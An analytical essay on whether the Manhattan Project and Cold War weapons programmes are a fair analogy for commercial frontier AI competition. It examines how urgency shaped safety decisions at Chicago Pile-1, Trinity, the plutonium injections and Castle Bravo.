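# Wartime weapons urgency and commercial AI competition: where the comparison fails and where it holds

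## The comparison between wartime weapons work and the AI race

Politicians, AI executives and scholars often compare the race to build advanced artificial intelligence with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Some want to copy the project's speed. Others warn that people on the project, in their hurry, accepted dangers they might otherwise have refused, and that people in AI companies may be doing the same. The strength of that warning depends on whether AI companies share the conditions that led people on the bomb project to accept those dangers.

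### The bomb project and the AI companies

The US government set up the Manhattan Project in 1942. The Army ran it under General Leslie Groves, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Industrial firms such as DuPont built and operated plants under government contract. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* puts the cost at $2 billion, or about $30 billion in the prices of 2019, when it seems to have been written. The project produced two working types of weapon in three years. Its scientists tested one bomb in July 1945, and American aircraft dropped one each on Hiroshima and Nagasaki the next month.

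The Allies first set out to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany, the centre of modern physics before the war, would build one first. The fear was mistaken, but nobody on the Allied side knew this at the time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounted that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942 because the armaments minister Albert Speer and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. For a question about safety decisions, the fear matters more than the facts because the people at Los Alamos acted on it.

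Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies sell access to their models through chat assistant subscriptions, usage-based fees for other firms' software, and contracts with businesses and governments. They compete on how capable a model is, what it costs to run and how soon they release the next one, and they bid against each other for researchers, chips and capital. Governments buy these models and seek to regulate them, but rarely build their own. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) cites figures showing that firms produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments produced two.

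Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, made the same contrast with the Manhattan Project. In AI, the main actors, intellectual property and investment are all private, and the firms are racing for market share. Poneman cites one estimate of the prize at $14 quadrillion in present value, more than a hundred times the world's yearly output, though he reasonably treats the number as highly uncertain.

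### Who uses the Manhattan Project label

The most explicit call to repeat the Manhattan Project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. The top recommendation of the 32 in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. A commenter in the online discussion *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) pointed out a less noticed clause that would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The government would therefore pay existing firms to do much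 of the building. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, noted that the proposal came when Congress and the administration had little wish to regulate the industry.

In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). He also predicted that the United States would win it (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*). His department has since posted on X that "AI is the next Manhattan Project" (quoted in Angry Planet, *Which Way to Armageddon?*).

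The Manhattan Project label then appeared in an official order. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Energy Department to build a computing platform for science that combines its supercomputers with federal research data, train scientific models on it, and show it working on at least one national challenge within 270 days. The aim, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), is to double the productivity and impact of American science. Scientific American noted that the order has no defined budget. In the White House announcement, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for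 Scientific Discovery* (2025), officials credited the Apollo Program as the inspiration. The same label has therefore been applied to a state-funded effort to build AGI quickly, a race that private firms were already running, and a research platform for the national laboratories.

Other writers invoke the bomb project to argue against haste. In a 2025 paper that Nolan describes, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned that a government-backed dash for superhuman AI would provoke rival states into countermeasures. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) studied a well-known history of the bomb to learn why physicists kept building something they thought could end civilisation, and found their reasons close to those that AI developers give now. A writer in a Common Dreams opinion piece recalled that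 wartime secrecy stifled the scientists' objections. These writers make a claim about how people behave under pressure, and that claim, rather than the call to mobilise, needs testing against the differences between the two cases.

### What scholars do with the analogy

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI, and kept 43 of them. They fall into four problem areas:

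- The early development and governance of a transformative technology. Here scholars study the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret, and the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal to hand dangerous nuclear work to an international body.
- International security risks and strategy, where they borrow ideas such as deterrence and control of scarce inputs.
- International institutions and agreements, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as the favourite model.
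- Domestic safety regulation, where the lessons come mostly from nuclear power and include incident reporting and liability.

Most of this work, as Hatz describes it, concerns how governments might control a dangerous technology. Much less of it concerns how haste affected the safety decisions of the people building it. The philosopher Toby Ord is a partial exception, because he argues against plans that leave AI safety work until just before the most powerful systems arrive. Soviet spies got secrets out of Los Alamos despite its security, so he reasons that AI rivals would be close behind and little time would remain for safety work.

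The scholars in the review acknowledge that AI differs from nuclear technology in several ways. AI is software, so it is harder to monitor than nuclear materials, which are physical. It is also developing faster. Private industry dominates AI, whereas states took control of nuclear technology early. And there is no shared view of AI's risks like the one that formed around nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

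Hatz disagrees with the common criticism that such differences invalidate the comparison, because several uses of an analogy don't require close similarity. Nuclear strategy provides concepts for describing a rivalry, even when the conditions differ. It also provides cautionary lessons, including cases where a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. And the radical proposals of the 1940s make it respectable to discuss equally ambitious ones today.

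This seems right for those uses, but none of them is a prediction. The argument that AI companies will cut corners because the bomb-makers did is a causal claim, which does need the two cases to be similar, at least in whatever caused the corner-cutting. Two limits that Hatz takes from the literature also matter more for causal claims than for the other uses. There was only one Manhattan Project, and nobody can rerun it without the hurry to see what would have changed.

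### The critics

Klyman and Piliero hold that the differences between the two technologies "are more significant than the similarities". They grant one useful similarity, that both depend on scarce physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a model needs advanced chips. But they argue that a country can run a power reactor without taking the steps needed only for a bomb, while the same AI system that helps chemists find drugs could help a terrorist make neurotoxins. Reactors and centrifuges are also hard to move unnoticed, whereas anyone can copy a model once a company has released it openly. They would therefore look to agreements about conduct in cyberspace, at sea and in outer space, where states restrained behaviour without containing the technology.

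Their article includes a chart of ten features that nuclear weapons and AI share and ten that only AI has. The second list includes "is led by the private sector", "is becoming much cheaper" and "can resemble human intelligence". Many of the chart's entries matter a great deal to the article's question, whether nuclear-style controls would stop AI from spreading, but their relative importance changes when the question is about haste. Whether a manager with a launch date will overrule a safety team depends little on how easy the model is to copy. It may depend heavily on who employs the manager, but the chart doesn't show whether it does.

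Gibbons, writing in September 2026, thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and identifies command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing as neglected parts of the problem. Yet she finds the comparison partly useful on command and control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier AI company can likewise decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people, though the harm would come later and through the people who misuse it. The comparison holds between government and company here because in both cases one person can make a grave decision. Gibbons's example concerns the command of finished weapons, however, and a president with minutes to decide is in a different position from an engineer with a deadline. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, also consider what nuclear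 governance can teach, and argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks.

### The transfer test

Martin and Halina go further than most critics by connecting each difference to a reason the Manhattan Project succeeded. The basic physics was already known, and the problem was clear. Refugees from Europe had brought an unusual share of the world's experts to the United States. Money was nearly unlimited, and fear of the Nazis made everyone work together. Martin and Halina concluded that AI lacked all five advantages, so nobody should expect a crash programme to deliver general AI as the Manhattan Project delivered the bomb.

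Their method has held up better than some of their findings, such as their claim that no single AI project came near the Manhattan Project's funding. By March 2025, Nolan was reporting a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, the Stargate Project, which is more than sixteen times their inflation-adjusted figure for the bomb. The causes of the Manhattan Project's success also need not explain its safety decisions. A laboratory might neglect a hazard for reasons unrelated to how well anyone understood fission.

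A list of differences can't settle whether a comparison holds, because any two cases differ in countless ways, most of them irrelevant to any given inference. A difference is a disanalogy, meaning that it weakens the inference, only if it removes or alters the cause of what someone wants to infer. The transfer test applies this idea to one habit at a time, using three questions: what caused the habit in the weapons programmes, whether that cause is present in AI companies, and whether anyone has observed the habit there.

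Suppose that military secrecy kept the number of people who could review a hazard small. Companies cannot classify documents, but they do have trade secrets and confidentiality agreements, which may exclude the same kinds of reviewer. If they do, and reviews in AI companies are in fact narrow, the wartime record is evidence about what to expect. If reviews are narrow for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of qualified people, the wartime case is only an illustration. If confidentiality excludes these reviewers but nobody has observed narrow reviews, something may be preventing them, or the relevant records may still be private. If there is neither exclusion nor narrow review, the comparison fails for this habit, though it may still hold for others.

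The habits to test are seven wartime patterns, recurring ways in which urgency changed safety decisions in weapons programmes:

- Accepting a known hazard: leaders know about a danger and go ahead because removing it would take too long.
- Momentum after the threat has gone: work continues although the original reason for hurrying has disappeared.
- Few reviewers: a small circle, mostly inside the programme, judges whether a risk is acceptable.
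- Costs to dissenters: people who object risk their jobs, their access or their reputations.
- Safety staff without power to stop work: specialists can advise and warn, but someone else decides whether to proceed.
- Harm to outsiders: danger falls on people who had no say in the decision.
- Late disclosure: the public, or the people at risk, learn of a danger long after the decision that created it.

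Five differences between the cases could keep the same cause from producing the same pattern. First, private firms rather than states do most of the AI work. A wartime government could conscript people and classify what they knew, while a company's employees can resign and its critics can sue. Second, no war has been declared, so governments lack the emergency powers and public tolerance for sacrifice that war brings, although American officials speak of competition with China in similar terms.

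The third difference is the source of the urgency. In the bomb project it was survival pressure, the fear of military defeat or destruction. In AI companies much of it is investor pressure, which comes from funders, creditors, share prices and the need for revenue. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, regards this financial pressure as what separates AI from the Manhattan Project. The two pressures might have the same effect on a safety decision if both make delay harmful to the person deciding. They might also end differently, since an enemy can surrender but a company's need for revenue has no comparable end point.

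The fourth difference is how far the harm could reach. Accidents in weapons work mostly threatened workers and people living nearby, whereas a failure in a widely used AI system could spread across the world. In the extreme case, it would be a shared hazard, with one company's failure endangering its competitors and everyone else. That could give every company a reason to be careful, or leave each one hoping that the others will be.

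The last difference is that the wartime project held a single full test before using its weapons, while AI companies release new models several times a year. Frequent releases let developers see how a system fails and correct it, which could expose dangerous behavior early. This works only if the failures are visible and small enough to survive.

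## Records of the wartime bomb project, 1942 to 1945

Finding what caused the wartime patterns requires reading what people on the bomb project wrote at the time and what they remembered later. The US government has since declassified much of the paperwork, which covers four decisions in some detail: where to run the first reactor, whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, how to handle fallout from the first test, and whether to inject plutonium into hospital patients.

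### The argument for hurrying

The case for building a bomb quickly began with Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they told British officials that about a pound of uranium-235, the rarer and lighter form of the metal, might be enough for a bomb, though far more is actually needed. They had no evidence that Germany was building one. But the theory was in print, so German physicists could have had the same idea, and a plant for separating the uranium might be too small to notice.

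They reasoned that no shelter could protect people from such a bomb, so the best defence was the threat to answer with another. Separating the uranium would take several months at best, so anyone who waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late. They called the matter "very urgent". They didn't assume that Britain would ever drop the bomb, and thought the number of civilians it would kill might rule that out.

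This reasoning requires only a possible rival, so the lack of evidence about Germany was no reason to relax. It also stops applying once Germany cannot build a bomb, because a bomb meant only to deter Germany then has no purpose. Secrecy accompanied the urgency from the start, because Frisch and Peierls feared that even a rumour might set a German scientist thinking. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995*, from Oxford's Bodleian Libraries, credits the memorandum with a role in launching both the British and the American projects.

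### A reactor inside Chicago

In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton ran the project's laboratory at the University of Chicago, where Enrico Fermi was preparing the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Success would show that reactors could make plutonium, the other possible bomb material. Compton had picked a forest site about 25 miles from the city for the reactor, but construction workers there went on strike in late October, and the site wouldn't be ready until the end of the year, according to UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*. Fermi suggested building the reactor on campus instead, under the stands of a disused football field. Compton agreed, which probably saved a month or two.

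Compton did not tell General Groves about his decision, nor the S-1 Executive Committee, the scientists who oversaw the work for the government. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that when the committee members found out, they imagined a chain reaction going out of control in a crowded city. Groves ordered one more review before acting on his plans, but nobody stopped the reactor. Compton also kept the decision from the university's president, Robert Hutchins. He later explained that Hutchins could only have said no, and that this would have been the wrong answer.

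The reactor ran on 2 December. According to the National Park Service, it had no radiation shielding or cooling system, and Compton relied on Fermi's assurance that a catastrophic failure was unlikely. The historian Spencer Weart told the Illinois broadcaster WILL that the risk was lower than the committee had feared, with the people in the room in danger but not the city. Fermi raised the reaction in steps and broke off for lunch when it was going well. If Weart is right, the episode is better evidence of narrow review than of recklessness.

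Fear of Germany explains the hurry. German leadership in neutron research was on everyone's mind, according to a history published by Argonne National Laboratory, which grew out of Compton's laboratory. Military secrecy explains why nobody warned the neighbours. But neither fear nor secrecy explains why Compton bypassed Groves and the committee, who were entitled to know. He seems to have avoided asking people who might refuse, as managers also do in peacetime.

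### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Also in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb would be hot enough to fuse hydrogen nuclei in air and water. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) describes the feared chain reaction, in which heat from the fusion would cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere was consumed. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

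Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the answer in report LA-602. They concentrated on nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. A burning region can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it. Most of the loss is radiation from fast-moving electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it.

The three physicists chose the more dangerous assumption where they lacked measurements. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide and that each reaction releases the largest plausible energy. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, although the margin narrowed as the temperature rose. A bomb would have to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air to reach the worrying temperatures, far more than the weapons then under consideration could heat. The physicists still asked for more work,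 because the argument was complicated and there was little experimental evidence.

Hackaday and many other retellings date LA-602 to about six months before the first bomb test, but the report is from August 1946, a year after the test. The physicists had studied the question earlier. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1991 interview, quoted in a forum post by undefined314, that Konopinski's work "put the question really at rest". But it is hard to reconstruct how complete the written case was in July 1945. A few physicists inside the project judged a danger to everyone on Earth, and nobody outside it checked their work. The obvious reason is secrecy.

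Compton's remark, if he meant it at the time, sets a limit on what fear of defeat could justify. But he was recalling the episode years later, and nobody had to act on the principle. The calculation took a few people some time and did not delay the project.

### Fallout from the first test

The test at the Trinity site in New Mexico, on 16 July 1945, forced a choice between safety and the schedule. The National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified documents, has assembled the planning papers. A month before the test, two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and make evacuation necessary. By 6 July they had changed their emphasis, arguing in *Improbability of Danger from Active Material Falling from Cloud* (Hirschfelder and Magee, 1945) that much of the material would probably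 stay in the air as fine smoke. They may have improved their physics or felt pressure. Hirschfelder later recalled that very few people had believed the original forecast.

In June Captain James Nolan, a doctor in the Los Alamos medical group, took a plan for monitoring and evacuation to Groves for approval. Groves feared that an evacuation would attract the press and endanger secrecy, and he asked whether Nolan was a "Hearst propagandist", after the newspaper owner known for sensational stories. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, persuaded him, and the prospect of legal claims also gave Groves a reason to want measurements. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves told the governor of New Mexico that an evacuation might be necessary. The planners prepared a cover story for everyone else, which said that an ammunition dump had exploded and that gas shells in it made the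 area unsafe.

Meanwhile, planners raised the radiation dose they would tolerate. The safety standard was 0.1 roentgen (a unit of radiation exposure) a day. Nolan's plan set a ceiling of 5 roentgens in one exposure. Six days before the test, Oppenheimer approved evacuation only if people's total exposure reached 60 to 100 roentgens. That was at least 600 times the daily standard, though one figure is a total and the other a daily rate. A closer comparison is the allowable dose over two weeks, which Louis Hempelmann, who headed the medical group, later gave as 1.4 roentgens. The higher threshold also made an evacuation, and the publicity it would bring, less likely.

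The medical group's history, issued by Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory (1947), contains the clearest evidence of haste. Nolan had asked for weather with a fairly strong wind to carry the cloud away from the towns. In late June the group learned that it could not count on this because of "the pressure being brought to bear to shoot as soon as possible". At a meeting on 12 July, project leaders chose 16 July for the test, if possible, for "other reasons" not explained in the group's notes. Historians usually connect this date to President Truman's meeting with Stalin at the Potsdam conference, which opened on 17 July.

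The safety staff had some authority. Warren had to give final clearance to the medical plans, and the physicist Joseph Hoffman could order an evacuation. A detachment of 140 enlisted men and four officers waited with vehicles and two days' supplies for 450 people. But the doctors couldn't hold the test until they had the weather they wanted.

The next day monitors found a house that the Army's map had missed. An elderly couple named Ratliff and their grandson lived there, near a canyon where readings had been very high. The doctors discussed moving them and twice decided against it. Hempelmann later estimated that the family had received 47 roentgens in two weeks, and rain had probably washed radioactive material into their drinking water. The National Security Archive found no sign that anyone told them about possible health risks. A girls' camp at Ruidoso also received significant fallout,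 but nobody monitored it. Hempelmann said years later, "So we just assumed we got away with it."

Warren told Groves on 21 July that the dust had been a potentially very serious hazard over a band nearly 90 miles long, and recommended that future tests take place at least 150 miles from any population. He was franker the next day in a private letter to Nolan: "Boy what a narrow escape." He wrote that many people would have died in the steady wind they had originally planned for. Because of the hurry, the test went ahead without the weather the doctors had chosen, and the slow, shifting winds they got instead may have saved lives. Since that was luck, the outcome is weak evidence of how well anyone had weighed the risk.

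Researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout from the Trinity test could account for 9.7% of thyroid cancers and 0.3% of all cancers among New Mexico's 1945 population. Congress left the state's residents out of a 1990 compensation law for people exposed to nuclear tests and did not include them until 2025.

Germany had surrendered two months before Trinity, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain the rush. The war with Japan and the timing of Potsdam are better explanations. Secrecy explains the false stories and much of Groves's resistance to evacuation. Any large organisation would recognise his concern about lawsuits and newspapers.

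### Plutonium in hospital patients

The last decision began as an attempt to protect workers. By early 1944 chemists were about to handle plutonium in gram quantities, and some of them remembered the women who had died after painting watch dials with radium. Moss and Eckhardt, in *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments*, used Los Alamos memos to reconstruct what followed. Project managers set a provisional limit of 5 micrograms of plutonium in the body, and then needed a way to tell which workers were close to that limit.

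Urine was the practical thing to measure, but the result meant little unless doctors knew what share of its plutonium the body excreted each day. Animal studies suggested about 0.01%. At that rate, a worker who excreted 0.1 nanograms a day would be carrying 1 microgram, well under the limit. But excretion rates differed between species by up to a factor of five. If people excreted plutonium five times more slowly than the animals, the same worker would be carrying 5 micrograms and should stop work.

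On 1 August 1944 gas pressure in a newly opened tube of plutonium solution shot some of the liquid against a wall and back into the mouth of a young chemist, Don Mastick, who swallowed a little. His colleagues were already uneasy that the doctors couldn't detect dangerous amounts in the body. The laboratory also needed better detection for production. Moss and Eckhardt write that it could not keep guessing which skilled people to take off urgent work. On 29 August Hempelmann recorded a plan, agreed with Oppenheimer, Warren and the chemist Joseph Kennedy, that included "tracer experiments on humans". Oppenheimer had said he would prefer any such work to happen elsewhere, since Los Alamos had no research hospital.

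Between 1945 and 1947 doctors injected plutonium into 18 patients at Oak Ridge and at hospitals linked to the universities of Rochester, Chicago and California. Hymer Friedell, who oversaw the first injection at Oak Ridge, had written to Hempelmann about the "considerable clinical material" available there, the Nuclear Museum reports. The first patient, Ebb Cade, was 53 and apparently healthy. He lived another eight years and died of heart failure, according to Moss and Eckhardt.

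A presidential panel, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), reviewed the evidence in the 1990s. In the *Conclusion* to its chapter on the injections, all but one member agreed that, on the most plausible reading of the record, the doctors expected no medical benefit for the patients, who probably didn't know this and so probably hadn't consented. The injections carried no expected short-term danger, but put the patients who lived long enough at risk of cancer. The committee could not establish whether the plutonium had physically harmed any of the patients. It accepted that the doctors wanted to protect workers and that the results still do so, but it judged the experiments unethical and saw no reason why the project couldn't have found willing volunteers.

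Urgency therefore explains why the doctors wanted human data quickly, but not why they deceived people to get it. ACHRE traced the deception to the ordinary medical practice of the period, when physicians often experimented on patients without telling them. A 1946 letter described such injections in California as consistent with the hospital's usual methods. Most of the 18 injections also took place after Japan surrendered.

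The long silence afterwards had another cause. When the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947, one of its officers refused to declassify a report on the injections. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* shows from the commission's own papers that he feared a "devastating lawsuit" and the publicity that would come with it. In July the heads of the biology and health divisions at Argonne National Laboratory judged that releasing the report wouldn't harm the national interest, but the commission still withheld it. The patients, their families and the public learned nothing until the 1970s.

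### After the German threat had gone

If fear of a German bomb drove the project, work should have slowed once that fear proved groundless. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British scientists had concluded by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. The British seem to have made no great effort to tell the Americans, who didn't accept what they did hear. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos, which followed the Allied armies through Europe, examined captured papers in Strasbourg. Its scientists concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one.

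The project kept its pace. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves expected the first uranium bomb around 1 August 1945 and a test of the plutonium design in early July. Both forecasts were off by only days. The plutonium bomb delays he mentioned had technical causes.

One scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat of the British team, is known to have left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience when the German threat disappeared. He wrote in the *Rotblat Account* that he had joined only to deter Hitler. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of the year he saw no reason to stay. When he asked to leave, security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. They conceded that the file was worthless, but still forbade him to discuss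 his reasons with colleagues. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the usual story of his departure is too simple, and that it seems to have become public only in 1985.

Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought a bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide. CERN Courier also noted that few people at Los Alamos questioned continuing the project, although it was common knowledge there that Japan lacked the means to build its own bomb.

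Organised objections came mostly from Chicago, where the urgent work was largely finished. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited land before using it on a city. The Franck Report also predicted an arms race if the United States struck without warning. In July Leo Szilard, who had once pressed for the bomb as a defence against Germany, gathered 70 signatures on a petition asking Truman not to use it unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. The petition did not reach Truman before the attacks. Both documents concerned the use of the finished weapon, so they are weak evidence of how the project treated people who objected to its safety practices.

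Historians have offered several reasons why the work continued, and most of them could all be true. The war with Japan gave officials a reason to hurry even though Japan posed no nuclear threat. The government had also spent nearly $2 billion, and officials had a personal stake in justifying it. James Byrnes, a senior adviser to President Roosevelt, warned him in March 1945 that failure would bring a harsh investigation. Groves's dinner remark and the Potsdam timetable are consistent with rivalry with the Soviet Union. What Rotblat heard from the scientists is consistent with institutional momentum, since they had nearly solved the problem and no one was asking them to stop. The documents don't show how much each reason contributed, but fear of Germany was probably not the whole cause, because the pace didn't slow once that fear was gone.

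### Comparing the decisions

Much of this evidence comes from participants with reputations to protect. Hempelmann's group wrote the history of its own fallout work, and Warren's letter to Nolan was more alarming than his report to Groves. Compton and Rotblat explained themselves years later. For decades it was unclear even who had formally approved the Trinity test. In *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, Anders (1988) found that earlier accounts had ignored the question or treated it ambiguously, and that the memoirs of Groves and his deputy didn't resolve it.

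Nobody can rerun the project without the hurry, but the pressures on it changed during the war, so the best substitute is to compare decisions made at different times. Compton took his shortcut at Chicago when a German bomb seemed possible, and the Trinity planners gave up their preferred weather after that threat had ended. Fear of defeat may have started the hurry, but a deadline that mattered to senior people could sustain it.

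The two risks also differed in who would suffer. Compton treated the possibility of igniting the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone on the project too, as a reason to abandon the bomb. Groves treated fallout on ranchers largely as a problem of secrecy and legal claims. This is thin evidence that leaders take more care over dangers they share, because checking the atmospheric risk did not delay the project, while waiting for better weather would have delayed the test.

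Military command explains less of this history than one might expect. Groves could rebuff a doctor or classify a document, and his officers could silence Rotblat. But civilian scientists chose the Chicago site without his knowledge, doctors planned the injections, and a civilian agency kept the injections secret after the war.

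## Weapons programmes and national rivalry without a declared war

The scientists at Los Alamos kept hurrying after the German threat was gone, but their country was still fighting Japan. Peacetime weapons programmes are better evidence of whether the urgency depended on a war. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never declared war on one another after 1945, yet all three governments rushed to build nuclear weapons.

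### The Castle Bravo test

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American officials then argued about whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful. The committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), chaired by Oppenheimer, saw no valid military use for such a weapon. Lewis Strauss, an AEC commissioner, feared what might follow if only the Soviets had it. In January 1950, President Truman decided to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb.

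In August 1953, weeks after an armistice stopped the fighting in Korea, the Soviets tested a thermonuclear device that they could turn into a bomb. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) recount in *Castle Bravo*, an official history, that the US government responded with an Emergency Capability Program to produce a deliverable weapon as soon as possible. Planners turned Operation Castle, a series of experimental tests in the Pacific, into a search for a design to rush into production. Some in Washington thought the future of the free world might depend on the first test, Bravo.

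Before the 1952 Mike test, the first of a full-scale hydrogen device, the task force moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. After the test, monitors found little fallout and could account for only about 5% of the debris. *Castle Bravo at 60* (Wellerstein, 2014) attributes this partly to the wind, which carried most of the fallout north while the monitors mapped what went south. The planners of the later Castle tests concluded that the earlier fears had been unrealistic. Budgets were also tight, so they made it policy to avoid evacuating islanders if at all possible, although commanders were to fire only if they expected no health hazard on inhabited islands.

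The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. It exploded on an artificial islet at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954 with a yield of 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Its fuel was a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was the lighter isotope, lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. A neutron that hits lithium-6 splits it into helium and tritium, and the tritium fuses with the heavy hydrogen. The designers assumed that lithium-7 would not react, but fast neutrons split it too, producing tritium and another neutron, so the bomb contained far more usable fuel than they had calculated. The government still classifies the full explanation, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of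 Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). One weapons designer later admitted, "We didn't know what the hell we were doing", as quoted in the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024).

This error probably did not cause the contamination of the inhabited islands. Kunkle and Ristvet found that the designers had sent the task force an upper limit of 15 megatons on 18 February. They also found that the rule was to protect people against the largest possible yield. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud of similar height, so a Bravo explosion of the expected size would still have spread fallout over the same atolls.

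The task force's own measurements suggest that the wind stayed close to the forecast, although Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, told reporters on 31 March that it had "failed to follow the predictions". Both Wellerstein and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017) repeat that the wind changed. At a briefing the midnight before the test, the forecasters' most pessimistic case had the light winds at 10,000 feet blowing towards Rongelap and Rongerik atolls. General Percy Clarkson, the commander, and Alvin Graves, the scientific director, went ahead because they and their staff expected fallout to take 12 to 15 hours to travel that far, too long for any to arrive. The important upper winds then differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees, and the weather officers objected to Strauss's account.

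The planners' serious mistake was about the top of the cloud. They modelled the dangerous debris as a column 15 miles wide and expected anything that rose into the stratosphere to stay there until it was harmless. Instead the cloud spread to roughly 100 miles across, and coarse coral particles fell out of it within hours. They had been warned in July 1953, when Harold Plank, who had directed the sampling aircraft at the Mike test, reported possible fallout from the top of the Mike cloud. The planners thought such fallout would take too long to land to be dangerous.

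The task force did take some precautions. It refused when two officers suggested relaxing the wind requirement, and its analysts doubled the period over which they expected fallout, from 6 hours to 12. Urgency led leaders to test a very large weapon before anyone understood its fallout, so Bravo is a poor example of leaders accepting a hazard they understood. The schedule also mattered, as it had at Trinity, but here it delayed the test. Winds were somewhat better on 27 and 28 February, when the device was ready, but Clarkson had orders not to fire before 1 March.

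### The islanders and the fishing boat

Fallout reached Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, about five hours after the explosion. A Marshallese senator later testified that children played in the white powder and ate it. Nobody had told the islanders what to do if fallout came. Jabwe, the local health practitioner, closed the wells on his own initiative.

The task force was slow to learn what had happened. An instrument on Rongerik went off its scale on the first afternoon, but the crew of an aircraft that had strayed from its planned route reported clean air, and two urgent requests for surveys sat in the flagship's radio room for about 12 hours. The task force removed 28 American servicemen from Rongerik on 2 March, 82 islanders from Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae on 3 March, and 154 from Utirik on 4 March. The people on Rongelap had received about 130 roentgens, and many developed burns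 or lost hair. The task force left about 400 people on Ailuk, although commanders expected them to receive a little under 20 roentgens and the limit for its own personnel was 3.9. Kunkle and Ristvet think two available ships could have evacuated everyone there.

The *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23, was fishing about 85 miles east of the explosion, outside the official danger area. The Americans had drawn that area to keep out spies, not to mark where fallout might land. The crew came home sick on 14 March, and newspapers around the world carried the story two days later. Wellerstein thinks the AEC might have kept the accident quiet for a while if only islanders had been harmed, but the AEC had no control over Japanese reporters and scientists.

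American officials, trying to limit the political damage, would not tell the crew's doctors what the ash contained, and Strauss suggested that the boat was probably a "Red spy ship". The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Some American doctors blamed his treatment, and the cause of death is still disputed. The US government paid Japan $2 million in January 1955, but the National Security Archive found that the exposed Marshallese received no compensation until the mid-1960s.

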